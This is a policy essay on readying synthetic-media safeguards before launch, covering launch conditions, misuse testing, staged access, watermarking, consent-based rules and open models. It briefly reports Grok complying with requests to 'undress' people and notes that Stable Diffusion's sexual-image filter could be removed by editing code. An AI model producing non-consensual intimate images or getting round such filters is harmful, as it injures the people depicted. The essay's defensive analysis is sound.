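A platform can add a sentence about synthetic images to an existing rule with very little effort, so it could do that before the next generator comes out. Having a working safeguard ready on release day is harder and often depends on the developer. Six proposals address this problem, and companies already practise most of them, though often for other risks.

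### Make a tested rule a condition of launch

Large AI developers already write rules before release for a few dangers. In a frontier safety framework, a developer names the capabilities that worry it most, tests new models for them, and commits in advance to the safeguards a model will need if it crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability in one of these areas until the model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the decision. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model became the first to reach the top threshold, "Critical", in September 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting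 security flaws.

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for synthetic media. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Sexual deepfakes are plausible, outsiders have measured how readily some tools make them, and nobody can recall one that has spread. But they are hardly "net new", because people have made them since 2017, and they may not count as severe, because they hurt people one at a time. In 2025 OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to the company's rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 it published a second framework to meet Californian and EU legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). This one covers "harmful manipulation", which might include a campaign of fake videos aimed at voters, but might not include a nude deepfake of a private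 woman, since that need not manipulate anybody.

Other developers have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 18% for how it classifies known risks, partly because its framework covered only cybersecurity, chemical and biological dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that existing frameworks put less emphasis on some kinds of risk than others, and that non-consensual intimate imagery is one of the less emphasized risks.

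Companies could copy the method without stretching frameworks meant for catastrophes. They would write the misuse rule, set a pass mark and hold back the tool until it passed. The EU has in effect imposed this for one misuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which created the December ban on "nudification" tools, bars a company from putting a system on the market if intimate deepfakes are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaner training data, refusal training, filters and a way to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

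A launch condition would have made the most difference for Grok. xAI already had a rule against pornographic likenesses, but Grok readily complied with requests to "undress" people and would have failed any serious test. Testing and filtering do take time and computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% in computing overhead. That monitoring addresses a cyber risk, and a filter for sexual images of real people has a narrower job and should add less.

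The weakness here is that the company marks its own test, so managers who ignored X's safety staff could also have lowered the pass mark. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that outside checks on existing frameworks are limited and that no standard audit exists. It is also uncomfortable to decide how many sexual deepfakes a tool may produce and still be launched. But a company that releases a tool without testing it also accepts a failure rate, without knowing what it is.

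### Test for misuse and publish the results

OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 gave no score for harmless-looking videos of people who had not consented, and OpenAI's filters then failed to stop such videos of Bryan Cranston. A more useful system card would list, for every rule in the usage policy, how many times testers tried to break it and how many times they succeeded. Such tests can be small. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found in 240 attempts that voice-cloning tools would usually imitate politicians. ElevenLabs could have run a similar test before its 2023 beta and discovered that nothing stopped users from cloning a celebrity's voice.

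Some of the most important tests carry legal risk. Someone who makes sexual images of children to find out whether a filter works may be committing a crime. The EU regulation allows for this kind of testing where national law provides a defence. Elsewhere, a company can separately test whether its filters recognise children in innocent pictures and whether they recognise sexual images of adults.

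Companies that worry about helping attackers by publishing weaknesses can publish success rates and keep the prompts private. It is harder to stop a company from testing only what it expects to pass, so the list of tests should match the list of rules. Publishing before launch also matters. OpenAI published the Sora 2 card on launch day, so nobody outside the company could point out the missing score while there was still time to act on it.

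### Widen access in stages

OpenAI widened access to voice cloning in stages, while X gave every account Grok's editing feature at once. Sora 2 was invite-only at first, but the app spread too quickly for that to limit the harm much.

Each stage of a release has to be small enough to limit the damage, but its users have to be varied enough to reveal how the tool could be misused. If one user in 1,000 would try to misuse a tool, there is about a 90% chance that a random group of 100 users would include no one who would, and a 95% chance that a random group of 3,000 would include at least one. Vetted partners are a poor sample because a company chooses them for being trustworthy. A developer would learn much more from a few thousand ordinary accounts, along with testers paid to behave like the 4chan users who abused ElevenLabs.

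Releasing Sora 2 to a small group first could have exposed the degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. while few people could make them. OpenAI would also have had to disable downloads to keep the clips from spreading. The company should set conditions for expanding access beforehand, such as staff answering reports of misuse within an hour. Otherwise, it is likely to expand in response to demand.

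People outside the early group have to wait for access, like the hospitals that could not use Voice Engine in 2024. Choosing the group at random is fairer than inviting people, but most people would still have to wait.

### Mark outputs and warn platforms before launch

The EU has turned the first part of this proposal into law. The European Commission confirmed the August and December dates in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). The February date concerns a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies comply.

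| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New generators must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, apart from people acting in a purely personal capacity |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty extends to generators that were on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | Under the Code, companies must make their watermark detectors work together |

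According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Code calls for at least two kinds of mark on most files, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Developers must also offer a detector, usually for free, and forbid users from removing the metadata. A company that violates the marking requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission's list (2026) includes OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI, but not ElevenLabs or xAI. The law also binds companies that haven't signed, and they have to show regulators that their own measures are adequate. ElevenLabs is one of the companies Google is working with on transparency (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

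The law doesn't require developers to warn platforms before a launch, though advance warning might be the cheapest improvement. Sending each platform sample files and a working detector a couple of months before release could have exposed the metadata mismatches behind many of the failures in Indicator's March 2026 test. Some companies would be reluctant to reveal their product plans, but sample files need not describe the product.

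Meta could remove the nude picture of an Indian public figure only because the account that posted it made its origin clear. If the account had hidden the origin, a watermark would have shown it to reviewers. Whether marks could have caught the fake Haifa video depends on which tool made it, which the Oversight Board did not report.

The proposal fails against people who use a tool that adds no marks or who know how to remove them. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that the Code makes detecting content with stripped marks optional because the software isn't mature enough. Experts convened by Goodman and colleagues agreed that forensic analysis is slow, and one could count only about half a dozen American companies and research firms doing advanced work on it. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, objects more broadly that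 the new duties can't by themselves deal with threats such as foreign interference. That is true, but marks are still useful for labelling viral videos.

### Word rules by harm and consent

Twitter's 2020 rule on misleading media aged better than Meta's rules on AI-altered speech and "photoshop" because Meta's rules named techniques. A rule about what happened to the person shown, and whether that person agreed to it, doesn't go out of date when the software changes.

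Two American state laws quoted by Goodman and colleagues show how much wording matters. Arizona requires a disclosure on any recording of a person that was created or intentionally manipulated with digital technology, if it appears within 90 days of an election. Read literally, that covers a retouched portrait. Indiana lets candidates sue over a recording altered without their consent, if it gives a materially inaccurate picture of them and a reasonable person couldn't detect the change. Indiana's law targets harmful recordings much more precisely, but it is harder to apply because someone must establish whether the candidate consented, whether the recording is inaccurate and how it would likely affect a viewer.

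Reviewers can't see consent, and they disagree about harm, so Facebook moved towards rules about visible details, such as orange hats. A company can avoid some of these problems by keeping a short public rule that rarely changes and a longer list of examples that staff revise whenever a new technique appears. Meta already does something similar when it drafts "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims" before critical events. A developer has an advantage over a platform because it can ask for evidence of consent before the image exists.

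Rules worded this way would have covered the altered Biden video and the fake interview with the Muslim health campaigner. They would have made little difference to the Haifa video, which showed no identifiable person and fell under a rule Meta already had. Such rules can also become too broad, since almost any unflattering picture harms someone. Mansour adds that AI origin alone does not justify restricting a post. A company therefore has to specify which harms its rules cover.

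### Assess the risk before a feature changes

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to assess systemic risks every year, and also before they deploy a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The British Online Safety Act requires a new assessment before a service makes a significant change. X's published risk reports, however, left out Grok.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom expects companies to test a model before they deploy it, put limits on prompts and outputs, restrict the manipulation of real people's images, and keep monitoring afterwards. Victims should also have a clear way to report abuse. The firm also notes that Ofcom's investigation could consider the sharing of Grok's images on X but not their creation, because the relevant offence was not yet in force. The government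 responded by promising to bring into force offences of creating or requesting such images.

Large platforms already employ people to write these assessments, so the extra cost is modest for them. A full assessment of every change would be a burden for a start-up the size of ElevenLabs in 2023, and a page or two on foreseeable misuse would be more proportionate.

The duty does little if nobody reads the assessment in time. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms publish their reports only after an outside audit, often long after launch. The Commission's investigation of Grok was still open eleven months after the scandal. A regulator could ask for a short summary of the assessment on the day a feature launches. The regulator would not have to approve the feature, but the company would have committed itself in writing, and the regulator would not have to spend months finding out what the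 company knew.

### What the Partnership on AI's supporters tried

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, charities, academics and news organisations, has promoted several of these measures as voluntary practices. It convened a group on AI-generated media in May 2019 and later produced its Synthetic Media Framework, which has guidelines for those who build the tools, create with them or distribute the results. Eighteen supporting organisations wrote case studies of how they had used the framework, and the Partnership's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) draws recommendations from those case studies.

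The case studies are small and fairly practical. A dating app improved its profile verification and prepared for an influx of AI profiles. A newsroom added AI risks to its existing standards, and a human rights organisation became clearer about how artistic projects should obtain consent. Every organisation studied found that disclosure fails if people don't understand the label.

Several of the recommendations would lead companies to write rules earlier. The Partnership wants companies to review their policies every quarter, with technical, policy, product and user-research staff in the same team. Such a team could have helped X's safety staff, who had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. The Partnership also recommends special response teams for known harms such as gender-based violence, and published policies with specific examples and a way to appeal. For depictions of people who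 have died, it advises companies to consult next of kin, estates or advocacy organisations.

The Partnership acknowledges that its sample is limited, and the organisations wrote their own case studies, so these are better evidence that the measures are workable than that they reduce harm. The case studies also don't show what happens when a measure conflicts with a launch. OpenAI was among the framework's first supporters in 2023, but two years later it released Sora 2 without a procedure for the families of dead people.

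### A worked example: another person's face on a live call

Suppose a company plans a feature that lets a user appear on a live video call with any person's face and voice, using one photograph and a short recording. The company's staff already know the main misuses, fraud and sexual deepfakes, from older tools. A live call makes both worse because the person being deceived has seconds to decide whether the caller is real, with no comments or fact-checker to consult, and there may be no post for a reviewer to examine afterwards.

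The public rule could be this short:

> You may use another person's face or voice on a call only if they have recorded their consent with us and have not withdrawn it. For someone who has died, we need the consent of their estate or next of kin. Everyone on the call must be able to see that the face or voice is synthetic. Even with consent, you may not use Stand-In to depict a child, to show anyone in a sexual situation, or to get money, passwords or access by pretending to be someone else. You may play a public figure without consent if the likeness is an obvious caricature.

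Nothing in it refers to photographs or face-swapping, so it would still apply if a later version generated the whole body. The ban on sexual calls is stricter than consent requires, and the company could relax it once it had a way to confirm consent to that particular use. The internal guidelines would start with examples:

| What happens | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who has lost her speech uses her own earlier voice | Allow. Staff confirm her identity if she can't read the consent sentence | She is the person shown |
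| A manager lets a colleague appear as her at a staff meeting, with the label showing | Allow | She agreed, and everyone can see the label |
| A comedian hosts a call as a cartoonish prime minister | Allow | Nobody would mistake the likeness for the real person |
| The comedian uses a realistic prime minister to prank a journalist | Refuse | The prime minister has not agreed |
| A user uploads a stranger's photograph and ticks a box marked "I have permission" | Refuse | The user's word is not the stranger's consent |
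| A man with his mother's recorded consent calls her bank as her | End the call and escalate | Consent does not permit him to gain access by impersonation |

Detection would begin when a user uploads samples of a face and voice. The person shown would read a randomly chosen sentence on camera, and software would compare their face and voice with the samples. A fixed sentence, like the one in OpenAI's consent check, is simpler, but an impostor might generate a recording of it in advance with another company's cloning tool.

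During the call, the company would draw a label into the picture and keep it there. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines warn that a single notice at the start may not be enough where people could miss it, and people often join calls late. The company would also watermark the video and sound. Anyone on the call could report it, with or without an account, and a reviewer could switch off the synthetic face during the call. The company could look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that uses one face to call dozens of strangers, without listening to every conversation, which would be a serious intrusion.

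At first, Stand-In would work only in the company's own calling service. If users could feed it into other calling apps, the company couldn't provide a report button or end a call there.

The company would set the pass marks before anyone ran the tests. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| Test before launch | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Testers try 300 times to register a person who has not agreed, with photographs, recordings and rival cloning tools | No successes |
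| 600 consenting people register, including people with strong accents and speech impairments | The software wrongly refuses no more than 30, and staff resolve those cases within two days |
| 200 people who have never heard of Stand-In join mock calls | At least 190 can tell afterwards which face was synthetic |
| Testers record 200 calls, compress the files and post them elsewhere | The detector finds the watermark in at least 190 |
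| Reviewers receive 100 reports about calls in progress | They act on at least 95 within five minutes |

The first test is less demanding than it looks. If 300 attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because a tool that let through 1% would block all 300 only about one time in twenty. But if users made 10,000 such attempts a day, a 1% rate would allow 100 impersonations a day. The company would need about 3,000 failed attempts to be equally confident of a rate below 0.1%. Both figures hold only for the kinds of attack the testers tried. If one attempt succeeded, the company would have to fix the fault and start again with new attempts, since it could easily tune the software to block the old ones.

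Two months before launch, the company would send sample recordings and its detector to other platforms and banks. It would then open Stand-In to 5,000 randomly chosen accounts before everyone else.

Some harm would still occur. An abusive husband could stand beside his wife while she read the consent sentence, and no software would detect the coercion. She could withdraw consent later if the company let her do it from any device, but he might already have made the call.

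### Uses that nobody foresees

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

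The first half of the dilemma, the difficulty of predicting how people will use a new tool, explains less of the delay in synthetic media rules than one might expect. A few uses surprised companies, such as the way people wanted to share their likenesses on Sora, but the most damaging misuses were familiar from older tools. A company that can't predict every use of a product can still write rules before release for the misuses it has seen before.

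How easily rules can be corrected after release depends on who holds the model. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct over relying on better forecasts. A company that runs a generator on its own computers can do this because it can change the rules overnight. X restricted Grok's image editing 16 days after introducing the feature, though it could not recall the images that people had already copied.

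Legislators also struggle to have rules ready before tools are released. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 without a ban on intimate deepfakes. The EU added one in 2026, and the regulation's preamble lists the widespread use of systems that make such deepfakes as a reason. The ban was late, but the EU had already planned for corrections by requiring regular reviews of the Act's list of prohibited practices.

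### Early rules and lawful speech

A company that writes a rule before it has real examples is likely to use broad words such as "deceptive" or "harmful", and cautious reviewers or filters will then block satire and news reporting too. The federal court that struck down California's law on election deepfakes was worried about this kind of burden on parody.

A company may not notice the harm done by rules that are too strict. Someone whose face appears in a fake can complain and perhaps get into the newspapers, but someone whose joke a model refuses to draw will usually just do something else. If bad press influences when companies change their rules, as the study by Marchal and colleagues suggests, the pressure after a launch will mostly be for stricter ones. A company could counter this by keeping a record of refused requests, letting outsiders study a sample, and giving each new rule a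 date on which it lapses unless staff renew it. The Partnership on AI's quarterly reviews would be a natural time to decide on renewals.

Narrow drafting also helps, but it can leave harmful uses lawful. The EU's ban lists the body parts it covers and excludes cartoons and non-realistic art. Artists can therefore tell what is lawful, but so can someone who wants to put a stranger in a bikini. In the Stand-In example, the early rule blocks speech like the comedian's realistic prank call. Such speech may well have more value than the company assumed, and labeled, recorded sketches would be a safer place to allow it first.

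### Rivals who release first

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain "more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that safety experts disagreed about the framework's 2025 update as a whole, and that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

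Clauses like this could undo a launch condition, since every company can point to another. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office told developers in July 2026 that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence and procedures. That discussion covered the most advanced general models and their systemic risks, so it doesn't settle what a maker of voice clones may do.

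Competition weakened the effect of OpenAI's restraint on voice cloning, but a company doesn't necessarily have to drop its own safeguards to survive. Descript and Resemble AI kept their spoken consent checks while rivals took the user's word that the speaker had consented. A company can still reasonably fear losing customers to a careless rival, which is the best reason to make the most basic checks a legal requirement for everyone who sells in that market.

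### Models that anyone can download

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run on a home computer. Its licence prohibited harassment and the exploitation of children, and the standard software came with a filter for sexual images, which users could remove by changing a few lines of code. Stability AI could not see what users made, suspend their accounts or take the model back.

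Of the six proposals, testing and the launch condition are the most useful here, because the developer still controls the model until release. It can, for example, leave sexual images out of the training data. Stability AI filtered them much more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Many users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and within weeks the company released a version with a looser filter. Users who disliked both could keep using the original. Filtering therefore gives some protection against misuse of a new model, but it doesn't affect older ones, and users can train a downloaded model further on whatever pictures they like.

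Staged access doesn't work for downloadable models, since one person in the first group can copy the files to everyone. Marks depend on software that the user can edit. The EU's marking duties apply to finished AI systems, not the models inside them, as Paul, Weiss point out, although model developers may sign the Code. Black Forest Labs, whose founders helped create Stable Diffusion, has signed it and has published versions of its own image models for download. Its signature may make it easier for companies that build on those models to comply, but it doesn't bind someone who runs one privately.

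The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes deals with such releases more directly. It applies where a system can produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification", and removing a filter by changing a few lines of code probably isn't significant. A developer who publishes a model with such a weak safeguard might therefore break the law. Under the regulation, what corrections are reasonable also depends partly on how the developer releases the system, and the text specifically mentions open-source releases. Regulators have not yet shown how they will apply either provision.

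After a model is released, the remaining control lies with the services people use to find and run it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies involved in AI-made intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media that Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, had banned content depicting real people. In its headline, 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to people who make non-consensual pornography. GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, also has a policy on synthetic media tools. Rules like these don't affect copies that people have already saved, but they make abusive tools harder to find, which matters because many people who would use a one-click website won't learn to install a model.
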